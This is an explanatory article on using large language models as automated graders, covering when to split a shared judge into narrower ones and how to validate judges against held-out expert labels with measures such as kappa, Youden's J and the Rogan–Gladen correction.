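# When to split one LLM judge into several, and how to test the decision

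## What an LLM judge is and what it means to split one

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of an AI system in place of a person. Companies that run chatbots, search assistants or coding agents use judges because their systems write far more than any group of experts could read. NAAIMES, an international network whose members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, calls this use of language models "LLM-as-a-judge" or "autograder" in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide advises evaluators to check any automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

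A shared judge grades everything the system produces. A team can split it into narrow judges that each handle one topic, one kind of request or one aspect of quality. A judge that grades only answers about drug doses, for example, can use a pharmacist's checklist that would be irrelevant to other answers. But someone has to write, check and maintain each judge, and experts have to grade enough answers to show that each one works.

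### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest design puts everything into one prompt. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes a prompt with four parts. The grading instruction and a scale describing each possible score stay the same, while the question and answer change with every item.

Some judges also get a reference answer. The judge in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, receives the task, a reference solution and the solution it grades. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends references for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. Questions about drug doses are an obvious candidate.

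The context a judge sees can change its verdicts a good deal. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, had a model grade the safety of 15,555 real health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. At first the judge saw only the last few turns. When they added a profile drawn from the user's earlier conversations and asked whether the answer was safe for that person, the share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. No clinician produced those scores, so they don't show which verdicts were right. Still, a team unhappy with its judge can try giving it more context before splitting it.

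The rubric is the set of criteria and level descriptions that the judge receives. A criterion is a single statement that the judge marks as met or unmet, or scores on a scale. As an invented example, a health-information assistant answers questions about general health, billing and drug dosing. A parent asks it how much paracetamol to give a four-year-old who weighs 16 kg, and it answers only "240 mg, every four to six hours". The dose is right, at 15 mg per kilogram, but the answer leaves out the daily maximum and the strength of the syrup, which the parent needs to convert milligrams into millilitres.

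A holistic rubric gives one overall grade, while an analytic rubric scores each criterion separately and then combines the results. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) add up the weights of the criteria an answer meets, subtract a penalty for each listed fault it contains, divide by the total of the positive weights, and limit the result to the range 0 to 1. Suppose the correct dose has weight 3, the daily maximum 2 and the syrup strength 1. The paracetamol answer then scores 3/6, or 0.5. If it had also recommended a medicine unsafe for small children, and that fault had a penalty of 3, it would score 0.

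An LLM judge can grade a single output, either as pass or fail or with a score, or it can pick the better of two. The practitioner's review *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* favours comparing pairs for subjective qualities such as tone, and direct grading for yes-or-no questions such as whether an answer is faithful to its source.

The form also affects what "agreement" with a reference label means. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that their judge matched the reference label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, 87% of the time. On four graded scales, it matched the label exactly 38% to 58% of the time and came within one step 85% to 93% of the time. Whether the judge looks reliable on those scales therefore depends on whether a score one step off counts as agreement. The invented assistant's judge avoids this problem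 because it returns pass or fail.

### Three ways to divide the work

The topic of an exchange is what it is about, and the user intent is what the user wanted from it, such as a fact, a draft or advice. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) recorded both for more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant. Medication came up under several of their twelve health intents. Some people wanted general information on how a drug works, others were worried about side effects, and others were managing a condition. A medication judge and a symptom-question judge would therefore divide these conversations differently. The boundary between topic and intent is not always clear. Costa-Gomes and colleagues class billing as an intent, while the invented assistant treats it as a topic.

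A quality dimension is one aspect of an output that a judge grades. Anthropic's post *How we built our multi-agent research system* lists five for the company's research assistant: factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and sensible use of tools.

The kind of split determines which judges see the paracetamol answer. If the team splits its judges by topic, the answer goes to the dosing judge, whose instructions cover doses by weight and daily limits. If it splits them by intent, the answer goes to the advice judge, which checks whether the parent could act on it tonight. Under the intent split, a request to draft a note telling the nursery about the last dose would go to another judge, although the topic is the same. If the team splits its judges by quality dimension, the answer goes to every judge. The accuracy judge passes it, but the completeness judge fails it.

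Splitting by topic or intent requires a router, a rule or classifier that sends each item to a judge. An item sent to the wrong judge is judged against the wrong checklist. A router can be very simple. *PReMISE* (2026), for example, asks a model whether a given rubric is relevant to a given user request and accepts only "yes" or "no". Splitting by quality dimension needs no router, but the team has to decide how to combine the verdicts, for example when an answer is accurate but incomplete.

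Combining these divisions also multiplies the number of possible judges. Four topics, three intents and five quality dimensions make 60 cells, each of which could have its own judge. Probably no team should build all 60. Each answer falls into five cells, one for each dimension. If experts graded 600 answers on all five dimensions, and the answers were spread evenly, each pairing of topic and intent would have 50. If the sample instead matched traffic, a topic with 10% of the traffic would have 60 answers, or about 20 per intent, which is very few for checking a judge.

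A team can look at the cells without building anything, because one shared judge can have its results reported by slice. A slice is a subset of items that the team defines in advance, such as all dosing questions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella broke down their judge's ratings by intent. The judge rated 33% to 48% of conversations about symptoms and conditions as high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those asking for general information.

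These figures describe the answers and cannot show whether the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of question. Measuring that requires expert labels, meaning grades from qualified people, in each slice. It would be rash to assume equal accuracy. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that reliability varied with the safety criterion and the type of harm. In several cases, judges gave the same verdict on most items, but their agreement beyond chance was close to zero.

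### Degrees of splitting

Some ways of splitting a judge cost much more than others. The cheapest is to ask one judge for separate scores in a single call. The *BenGER* judge does this, awarding points on each dimension of a legal answer for a total of up to 100. More scores do not always add information. Seven of the dimensions carry 90 of the points, and on the benchmark's case-solving exercises, those seven alone ranked the systems in the same order as the full rubric.

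A single call can even handle a crude split by topic or intent. A judging prompt in *J-Zero* (2026) has the model classify the question as maths, code, explanation, advice, writing or other, then apply the criteria for that class.

A judge can be split by giving each criterion its own prompt in a separate call. The model and the criteria can stay the same. This is done in the hope of avoiding a halo effect, where a good impression on one quality affects the verdict on another. Rao and Callison-Burch make separate calls the default in their open-source grading framework. Separate calls cost more, and the cost grows with the number of criteria. In one of the biology benchmarks that Dev and colleagues used, a single question can have as many as 22 items to check.

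Separate rubrics take expert time as well as computing. Someone who understands insurance writes the billing criteria, and a pharmacist writes the dosing criteria. A team can go as far as writing a rubric for every question. ResearcherBench does this, with 931 criteria for 65 questions. It is a test of AI research assistants on which Rao and Callison-Burch tried their framework.

With separate calibration, the team keeps the same judge and corrects its scores. If a shared judge is too lenient on dosing, the team can use expert labels on dosing answers to estimate by how much, and correct only the dosing scores. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) compares two ways of fitting such a correction. A statistical model is trained to predict expert ratings from the judges' scores, using sessions either from the same collection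 or from the other two. The expense is the expert labels, which are needed for every slice that has its own correction.

Rao and Callison-Burch also use "calibration" to mean putting a few correctly graded examples into the prompt, which takes less work. Five examples raised their judge's accuracy on college chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7%; 54 verdicts improved and 32 got worse.

The most expensive option is to train a separate model. Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma are existing examples, specialised in detecting undesired content. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found them usable for their intended purpose, but on custom criteria such as harm to a brand, they did worse on average than a general-purpose model of similar size. A team that trains its own judge can expect some of the same difficulty with new criteria when its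 policy changes.

This order is rough. On a busy service, twenty calls for every answer could soon cost more than a pharmacist's afternoon.

### How a split differs from a panel

Splitting a judge differs from using a panel, in which several judges all grade the same item on the same question and the team combines their verdicts by vote or average. In a split, the judges get different items or different questions. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed panels of smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, its panel outperformed a single large judge at less than a seventh of the cost.

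The errors of judges on a panel mostly don't cancel out, because the judges tend to make errors on the same items. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a weaker correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to only about 3.5 independent votes.

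A panel can make a verdict more stable, but it cannot supply information that all its members lack. If every model misses the omitted daily maximum in the paracetamol answer, combining nine votes will not reveal it. A single judge with a rubric that names the daily maximum might catch it. Narrow judges can also share errors, and several that run on the same underlying model probably have many of the same blind spots.

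Teams can also combine the two arrangements. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models each scored the same medical outputs on four qualities. The researchers averaged the three scores for each quality and later calibrated the results on 300 scores from expert panels, which had given higher scores than the models.

### When is a narrower judge worth having?

In the hypothetical assistant, dosing questions make up 10% of traffic. The shared judge agrees with experts on 70% of dosing answers and on a higher share of general health and billing answers. The team must decide whether to build a separate judge for dosing.

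The gain in overall agreement is little reason to split off a dosing judge. Even a flawless one would add only three percentage points, because dosing questions are a tenth of the traffic and the current judge already gets 70% of them right. A dosing judge that reached 80% would add one point. But a bad answer about a dose can do more harm than a bad answer about a bill, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella list unsafe medication or dosage guidance among the recurring failures in real conversations.

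The 70% is also hard to interpret on its own. If experts consider 70% of dosing answers good, a judge that passes everything will agree with them 70% of the time without catching any bad answers. Measures such as kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and Youden's J, which is zero for a judge that passes everything, are designed to detect this.

Published advice does not settle whether to split a judge. In June 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had tried several judges, one for each component of quality, and that a single call had been the most consistent and the closest to human judgement. In January 2026 Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggested grading each dimension with an isolated judge. Anthropic gave no figures for either. Dev and colleagues, who do give figures, found on four expert-graded benchmarks that breaking a rubric into weighted sub-criteria did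 consistently worse than using it whole, but their judges were models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, now long out of date.

None of these sources compares a shared judge with a dosing judge on dosing answers, which is the comparison the team needs. The team has to find out when a narrower judge improves agreement with experts enough to justify its cost.

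## How to measure a judge against held-out expert labels

The team considered a separate judge because the existing one agreed with experts on 70% of dosing answers, but that figure may be wrong. If it came from 50 answers, or from answers used to tune the judge's prompt, the true figure could easily be 60%. Even if 70% is accurate, it doesn't show whether the judge fails good answers or passes bad ones. To find out, the team needs held-out labels, which are expert labels that nobody used to write, tune or choose the judge.

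### Collecting the labels

The team first draws a fixed number of answers at random from each topic, because a sample that matched traffic would contain few dosing answers. It then has to weight each topic by its share of traffic when calculating any overall figure. Otherwise dosing, which is a tenth of the traffic, would count for a third of the result.

At least two experts grade every answer, without seeing each other's grades or the judge's. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues did this in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) for a judge that classifies the sources an AI system cites in answers about the news. Two experts who had not helped write the grading standards labelled each source independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The researchers used about 230 labelled sources to tune the judge and held out about 150 others to test it.

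The team divides its own labels in the same way. It can use the building part freely, to find examples for the prompt or see where the rubric is vague. It does not use the test part until the judge is finished. Answers to the same question, or to near copies of it, should go into the same part, because otherwise the test would contain questions that had already shaped the judge.

The team then scores the finished judge once on the test part, because picking the best prompt inflates its score on the tuning labels. Suppose the team tries ten prompts on 50 labelled answers, and each prompt would agree with experts 80% of the time in the long run. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 88% by luck alone. Prompts for the same model share many errors, so the real inflation is smaller. Goldfarb and colleagues reran their judge on the tuning labels after every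 change, which is why they needed a separate test set. If a disappointing test result leads the team to rewrite the judge, the test labels have become tuning labels, and the next version needs new test labels.

### Agreement, kappa and Youden's J

Suppose the test part contains 300 dosing answers, of which the experts consider 200 good and 100 bad. The judge passes 170 of the good answers and 60 of the bad ones.

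Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict. Here the judge passed 170 good answers and failed 40 bad ones, so it agreed with the experts on 210 of 300, which is the team's 70%. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, 170 of 200, or 0.85. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, 40 of 100, or 0.40. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or 0.25. The judge passes 60 of the 100 bad dosing answers, which the team could not have learned from the 70% alone.

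Kappa compares raw agreement with the agreement that chance would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts pass 66.7% of these answers and the judge passes 76.7%. Two graders passing answers at random at those rates would both pass an answer 51.1% of the time and both fail it 7.8% of the time, so chance agreement is 58.9%. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.589) / (1 − 0.589), or 0.27.

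A judge that passes every answer has high raw agreement with the experts when nearly all the answers are good. If 90% are good, its raw agreement is 90%, but chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. A judge that recognises 85% of good answers and 85% of bad ones is far more useful, yet its raw agreement is only 85%.

| Judge | Share of answers that are good | Raw agreement | Kappa | Youden's J |
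|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity and specificity both 0.85 | 90% | 85% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| The same judge | 50% | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Shared judge on dosing | 67% | 70% | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The second and third rows describe the same judge with the same error rates, but its kappa rises from 0.46 to 0.70 when the answers are more evenly mixed. If a team finds different kappas for billing and dosing, the difference may therefore come from the answers rather than the judge. Youden's J avoids this problem, but it treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. For dosing, passing a dangerous answer is worse than failing a safe one, so the team should look at specificity separately.

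LLM judges often have low specificity. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 language models check whether labels written by other models were valid. The 14 models unanimously accepted about 58% of the valid labels but unanimously rejected only 2% of the invalid ones.

### How many labels are enough

For a proportion *p* measured on *n* answers, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 80% agreement, that is about 11 percentage points with 50 labels, and quadrupling the labels to 200 halves it to 5.5 points. With 50 labels per topic, the team could not tell a judge that agrees with experts 75% of the time from one that agrees 85% of the time.

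Estimating specificity takes even more labels, because only the bad answers count towards it. The 100 bad dosing answers give a specificity of 0.40, with a margin of about 10 points. If only 10% of a topic's answers are bad, 200 labels would include 20 bad answers, and a measured specificity of 0.70 could be off by 20 points.

A team may want to collect extra bad answers if they are rare. Goldfarb and colleagues similarly oversampled classes that were rare in ordinary use. But the team should not find bad answers by picking those the judge failed, because the bad answers it passed would then be less likely to reach the experts, and its specificity would look better than it is. User complaints are a safer way to find bad answers, though they also give a biased sample. Adding bad answers also means the sample no longer shows how common they are in ordinary use.

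### Experts as the yardstick

Experts disagree with each other, so a judge's kappa of 0.60 is hard to interpret without knowing the kappa between two experts. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 professional questions in law and finance, reports both. For 101 tasks, two experts and three candidate judges marked whether answers from two AI models met each criterion in the task's rubric. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. The judges' average kappa with the two experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini therefore did about as well as another expert, and the researchers chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

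These figures show only that the best judge did about as well as the experts. The experts scored slightly higher on F1, 0.813 against 0.802, which combines the share of cases a grader finds with the share of its finds that are right. The researchers also pooled the grades from all criteria before computing kappa, so a judge that was excellent on law and weak on finance could have had the same result. A team considering a split needs to measure, for each slice, how well the judge agrees with experts and how well experts agree with each other. If two pharmacists reach a kappa of only 0.3 on dosing answers, the team needs to improve the rubric before it works on the judge.

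The judge and the human experts also have to be compared with the same reference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared judges with human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can verify, the judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.418 with a single rater's scores, while two raters had a correlation of 0.474 with each other. When the judges were compared with the average of three raters, their correlation rose to 0.519, which would have put them above the humans. The judges' scores were no better, but an average contains less noise than one person's scores, so almost anything correlates with it better. The same bias arises when a team compares its judge with labels that a senior expert has settled, but compares its experts only with each other. The researchers avoid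 it by holding out one rater and comparing both that rater and the judge with the average of the other two.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a yes-or-no decision. Their test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the judge and that annotator each agree with the remaining annotators.

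Suppose three pharmacists grade 100 dosing answers, and the judge and the first pharmacist are each compared with the other two. The judge matches those two at least as well as she does on 85 answers, and she matches them at least as well as the judge does on 92, with ties counted for both. The judge is therefore seven points behind. Calderon and colleagues allow a deficit of 20 points when the annotators are experts and 10 when they are crowd workers, because a judge is much cheaper than a person. A paired *t*-test checks whether the judge's true deficit is below the allowance, and in this case it clearly is. The procedure is repeated for the other two pharmacists, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if the tests show that its deficit is below the allowance for at least half of the three pharmacists.

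The researchers tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. The results often depended on the quality being graded. On images of skin lesions, every model passed for colour but did poorly on shape, such as asymmetry. On emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed for sensitivity, and every model failed on four of the ten qualities. A single result for each dataset would have hidden these patterns, so a team that uses the test should run it on each quality separately.

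That version of the test requires a fixed group of annotators who all grade the same items, and few teams can keep three pharmacists on one job for long. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and measures how well the three labels agree before and after one is replaced with the judge's. The judge passes if there is enough evidence that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough, but each needs labels from at least three people.

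Newer models still failed the test more often than they passed. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges that reasoned step by step passed in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset (35.3%). Choosing the best prompting method for each judge raised this to 47.3%. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. One image dataset had known correct answers, which made it possible to check the test itself. Eight of the nine judge set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average human annotator there passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

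Both tests depend on the human annotators they compare the judge with. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when human agreement, corrected for chance, is below 0.2, because in their simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1. Calderon and colleagues warn that a judge can look good compared with weak annotators. For example, if a dosing judge does as well as three medical students, that doesn't show it can replace a pharmacist.

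A pass means the judge can stand in for one more annotator of the same kind. It doesn't show whether a dosing judge would do better than the shared one. To learn that, the team needs both to grade the same held-out answers.

### What to do when experts disagree

Some disagreements between experts are slips that a senior expert can settle, but others come from the rubric. Goldfarb and colleagues treat persistent disagreement about one standard as a sign that its definition is ambiguous, and they rewrite the definition before they finish the labels. The standards then stay fixed so that nobody can improve the judge's score by changing what the labels mean.

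They require their experts to reach at least 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two raters and missing labels. When the experts labelled the political lean of answers, they reached 0.65 on the test set, just below the threshold. When they marked whether a news source was state-controlled, they reached 0.93 on the tuning set but only 0.69 on the test set. State-controlled sources were rare in the test set, so the 95% interval for the second figure was wide, from 0.52 to 0.83. A team could easily mistake a drop like that for a real decline in agreement.

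Qualified people sometimes hold different views. One pharmacist may pass the paracetamol answer even though it omits the syrup's strength, because the bottle states it, while another may fail it for that omission. Goldfarb and colleagues take such cases to a larger group of experts and, if that group cannot agree, use a majority vote. This produces a single label to test against, but they acknowledge that it erases ambiguity that may matter.

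In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) preserve ambiguity by asking raters to select every grade they consider reasonable. If a pharmacist finds both "pass" and "fail" defensible but has to choose one, the choice may be almost arbitrary, and a judge that chooses the other is marked wrong. In their experiments, the usual forced choice could lead a team to select a judge that performed about a third worse than the one their method selected. A team could more simply add a "maybe" option for answers where either grade is reasonable, then check whether its judge's errors fall on clear or doubtful cases.

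### From the pass rate to the share of good answers

Once a judge is running, the team will mostly look at its pass rate. The shared judge passes 76.7% of dosing answers. This is not the share that are good, because some of the passes are mistakes and some good answers fail. If θ is the true share of good answers, then:

pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

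θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply this correction to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In simulations with 200 expert labels, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected pass rate almost never contained it.

The correction works only with the right error rates. Suppose the shared judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 across all topics pooled. The corrected estimate for dosing is then (0.767 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 77.8% good. With the judge's sensitivity and specificity on dosing alone, 0.85 and 0.40, the estimate is (0.767 + 0.40 − 1) / 0.25, or 66.7%, which matches the experts' 200 good answers out of 300. The pooled correction raises the uncorrected rate of 76.7% by about one point, when it should lower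 it by ten. Lee and colleagues assume that a judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled answers as on the new ones. Where that might not hold, they suggest estimating the error rates separately for each group of answers. Topics are an obvious way to form the groups, since Youden's J can differ between subjects.

Correcting the shared judge's dosing figures in this way removes the bias without a separate dosing judge, but it makes the estimate much less precise. The denominator is Youden's J, so at 0.25 any error in the numerator becomes four times as large. With the 300 labelled answers, the margin around the corrected estimate of 66.7% is about 18 points either way. If those answers are a random sample of dosing traffic, the experts' labels alone give the same 66.7% with a margin of about 5 points, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise. By Lee and colleagues' formula,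 a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 0.85 before the corrected estimate can be more precise than the same number of expert labels used directly. None of the seven judges they tested on users' choices between chatbot answers was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. The correction also doesn't identify which answers are bad, so it cannot help a team that wants to catch them individually.

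Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few expert labels with many judge verdicts. Its basic form takes the judge's pass rate on all answers and adds the average difference, expert minus judge, on the labelled ones. On the 300 labelled answers, the experts pass 66.7% and the judge passes 76.7%, a difference of −10 points, so the estimate is again 66.7%. The margin is about 6 points, much smaller than 18 but no smaller than the margin from the expert labels alone.

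Prediction-powered inference has a different weakness. It can be biased when the labelled sample and the new answers have different shares of good answers. Suppose the team had collected extra bad answers, so that half of its labelled sample was bad. The experts would pass 50% of that sample and the judge 72.5%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the 22.5-point difference from the judge's 76.7% pass rate on the new answers and give 54.2%, which is far too low. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would still be 66.7%, because it uses only the judge's error rates on good and on bad answers, which have not changed. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the shares differed.

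For dosing, the team should report the experts' own figure. If the share of good answers later changes, perhaps because the assistant has improved, the Rogan–Gladen correction can estimate the new share without new labels, but only roughly at this level of J. The correction would also fail if the new assistant made errors that the judge misses more often.

### Agreement among judges is no substitute

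Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether it is safe to trust several judges when they agree, instead of paying for expert labels. They had five models score 1,182 answers that three people had each rated, then compared the correlations between pairs of graders.

| Quality dimension | Two judges | Two humans | Judge and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
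| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two dimensions, which the researchers class as subjective, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did. But their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the level that people reached with each other, so agreement among judges doesn't show that they are as reliable as human raters. On task quality, the judges' agreement with people was 88% of the human level. Task quality was the only verifiable dimension, so the difference may be partly due to its particular rubric.

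The gap was wider when judges chose the better of two answers to medical questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Their average kappa was 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with human raters.

The judges in these comparisons seem to share preferences that people do not have, and adding more judges helps only up to a point. On linguistic acceptability, a single judge correlated at about 0.25 with the average of two human raters, while the third rater correlated at about 0.43. Averaging all five judges raised the correlation to about 0.38, and the researchers extrapolated that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40. On hallucinations, the extrapolated result came very close to the human level without reaching it, and on task quality, two judges were enough to exceed the human level.

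Even unanimous judges can be wrong. In *Beyond Consensus*, all 14 models accepted 26% of the invalid labels.

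## Whether a judge's accuracy carries over from one topic to another

A team that has checked its judge on general health questions would like to use it for dosing questions too, without having pharmacists check it again. If the judge is a general model with a judging prompt, whether the team can do this depends on what has to carry over from one topic to the other.

The team may need the ranking of outputs to carry over, so that better answers still score higher than worse ones. It may instead need the error rates (sensitivity and specificity) to carry over, or a score to keep its meaning. Suppose 80% of general health answers that score 0.8 are good. On dosing, the judge might still rank most good answers above most bad ones, even though only half of the answers that score 0.8 are good. This drop hardly matters to a team choosing the better of two drafts, but it matters a lot to one that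 releases everything above 0.8 without review.

### Error rates

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small open models as judges on eight benchmarks of maths, science and general reasoning. Each judge received a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and had to say whether the solution was correct. A program determined whether each solution was actually correct by comparing final answers. The top judges were right on 92% to 97% of the maths solutions, but only 76% to 80% of those for HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

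The drop in accuracy from maths to general reasoning differed greatly between model families. Limited to a ten-token verdict, Qwen2.5-7B was right 95.9% of the time on maths and 58.7% on general reasoning. Phi-4 and the Qwen 3 models lost only about ten percentage points.

Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the errors, because the judges were given the correct answer. Some errors came from giving a verdict without enough reasoning. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, rose from 71% to 95% when it could reason at length first. On maths, however, 8 of the 13 judges tested both ways did better with the short verdict. A team whose judge is weak on one topic can therefore try a different reasoning setting for that topic before trying other fixes.

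The high maths figures are also less impressive than they look. On GSM8K, one of the maths benchmarks, the two models that wrote the solutions were right 95% and 82% of the time, so a judge that marked every solution correct would have scored about 89%.

Youden's J avoids that problem. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured it for two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. The judges graded answers to multiple-choice questions from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each judge read the reasoning with the final letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The table gives J for each combination.

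| Subject | Mistral Large grading Gemma 3 | Mistral Large grading Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 4 grading Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 grading Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Law | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Engineering | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Both judges did best on maths, but how much worse they did on other topics depended on which model's answers they graded. On Gemma 3's answers, Gemma 4's J fell from 0.64 for maths to 0.18 for biology. On Qwen 2.5's answers it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, and the 95% intervals overlap. A judge therefore has no single error rate for biology. If a team replaces the model behind its assistant, the judge's old figures for dosing may no longer hold.

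The kind of error also changed with the topic. In biology, Gemma 4 passed about half of the wrong answers and most of the right ones. In engineering, it rejected about 90% of the wrong answers but also half of the right ones. On Qwen 2.5's answers, J was still fairly similar in the two subjects (0.53 and 0.43), so a team that compared only J would miss the change.

Fiedler scored the judges against an answer key, which probably makes them seem somewhat less accurate than they are. An answer that reaches the right letter by bad reasoning counts as good, so a judge that fails it for the reasoning is marked wrong.

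Choosing a judge on one topic and using it for every other topic is also risky. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judge models on three benchmarks and found that their ranks changed by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, Phi-4 was the best at right-or-wrong verdicts but came ninth at scoring open-ended conversations, where the judges' scores were compared with those of two much larger models. A version of Phi-4 trained to reason at length came first at scoring the conversations.

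### Comparing two systems

Teams often use a judge to find out which of two systems is better, but they can't rely on its errors to cancel out. On Fiedler's law questions, Mistral Large's errors did cancel out, by luck. It passed 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen 2.5's, when only 33% and 31% were right. Both figures were about 39 points too high, so the difference between them, 2.5 points, was almost exactly the true 2.6. Another judge, Gemma 4, had a much higher J on law, yet it scored Gemma 3 four points below Qwen 2.5.

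In biology, the judge's errors did not cancel out. Gemma 3 got 76.6% of the questions right and Qwen 2.5 got 71.8%, a 4.8-point lead for Gemma 3. But Mistral Large, the judge, passed 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers and 82.6% of Qwen 2.5's, which put Gemma 3 behind by 12.7 points. On the labelled answers, Mistral Large had marked wrong a quarter of Gemma 3's right answers and only about 1% of Qwen 2.5's.

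The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct pass rates for errors like these, but it needs expert labels. To save money, a team might measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the system it already runs, and reuse them for a new one. Fiedler imitated this by estimating the error rates on Qwen 2.5's answers and applying them to both models. When both corrections use the same error rates, most of the formula cancels on subtraction:

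corrected difference = (pass rate of A − pass rate of B) / J

Dividing by a J between zero and one makes the difference larger but keeps its sign. With a J of 0.38, the 12.7 points became 33 points in the wrong direction, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The difference in raw scores already had the wrong sign, so sharing the calibration did not cause the reversal. It did make the error much larger, and the team could not have detected the error from the interval.

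Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. A refined form of prediction-powered inference, with labels for both models, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 15 points, three times its true lead.

Shared calibration can mislead even when J is similar for both models. On the maths questions, the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points, and the differences in J were small enough to be chance. Shared calibration still put Gemma 3 six to nine points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. A team comparing two versions of its assistant on dosing therefore needs expert labels for answers from both.

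### Expert fields

Medicine has the most evidence. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, collected 49 studies and found that agreement with experts fell as tasks became less structured:

| Task | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Structured documentation | 0.82–0.93 |
| Semi-structured assessment | 0.64–0.79 |
| Complex reasoning | 0.47–0.71 |

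The ranges mix different measures of agreement, so the differences between them are only approximate. The review also gives a wider range, 0.47 to 0.90, for diagnostic reasoning. Still, all of these tasks are medical, which suggests that "health" is too broad for a team to assume a single error rate across it.

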